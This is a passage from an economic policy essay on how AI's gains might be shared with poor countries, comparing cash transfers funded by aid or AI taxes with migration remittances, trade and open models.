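Recent aid budgets suggest that gains are unlikely to be shared between countries. Preliminary OECD figures put government aid at about $174 billion in 2025. After adjusting for prices and exchange rates, that was nearly a quarter less than in 2024. The United States made the largest cuts, and Britain is lowering its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027. In dollars, the one-year fall was more than 25 times the $1.4 billion of firm AI pledges. Only part of the remaining aid goes to low-income countries.

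Governments that host AI companies will also want to spend the money from any new tax at home if AI puts their own voters out of work or reduces tax revenue from wages. The American proposals for public funds and dividends would pay Americans. A government that taxed Nvidia heavily to help Malawi would suffer all the political damage and get little visible benefit in return.

A host government might still have reasons to share. American and Chinese companies are competing for customers and influence in Africa and Asia, so cheap access or a local data centre can be a foreign-policy tool. Countries with large markets or important minerals can also bargain for a share, especially if they act together. Such bargaining favours India or Indonesia over Burundi, which has few customers and little that chip makers need.

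Over the next few years, larger developing countries will probably collect some VAT and perhaps digital taxes on AI, while the poorest countries will likely depend on donors whose budgets are shrinking.

### Do trade, migration and open models share more?

Some people argue that formal transfers are a distraction, because poor countries have usually gained far more from selling goods, sending workers abroad and copying technology. Much historical evidence supports this argument. South Korea and China, for example, did not become richer mainly through aid. Growth can also continue if donors lose interest and end their transfers.

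Migration is the strongest case. Suppose a worker from a low-income country earns $20,000 abroad and sends home $3,000 a year. That covers the $135 transfer for 22 people, and the worker gains as well. To match the full $94.5 billion, about 32 million more people would have to work abroad and send home the same amount. That is about a tenth of today's international migrants, so the increase is conceivable. But voters in many rich countries dislike immigration at least as much as aid.

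The gains from trade look small so far. In the earlier calculation, a 10 percent fall in the price of AI-intensive products was worth at most 0.19 percent of GDP to any group of developing countries, or $1.90 for someone with an income of $1,000. Exports could bring much larger gains if AI helped local firms sell new goods or services abroad, but AI is also taking over some of the services these countries export.

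Open models would have to benefit each adult in low-income countries by an average of $270 a year to be worth as much as the cash transfer. If only 1 percent of adults used them, each user would have to gain $27,000 a year, which is impossible where incomes average $1,000. If half used them, each user would have to gain $540, which is still a lot for a farmer but conceivable if AI brought her a doctor's advice, better harvests and a decent education for her children.

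In middle-income countries, many people can already take advantage of trade and open models, so these will probably spread more of AI's gains than cash transfers will. In the poorest countries, cash would help far more people now than trade or open models would, and some of it could pay for the phones and electricity needed to use the models.
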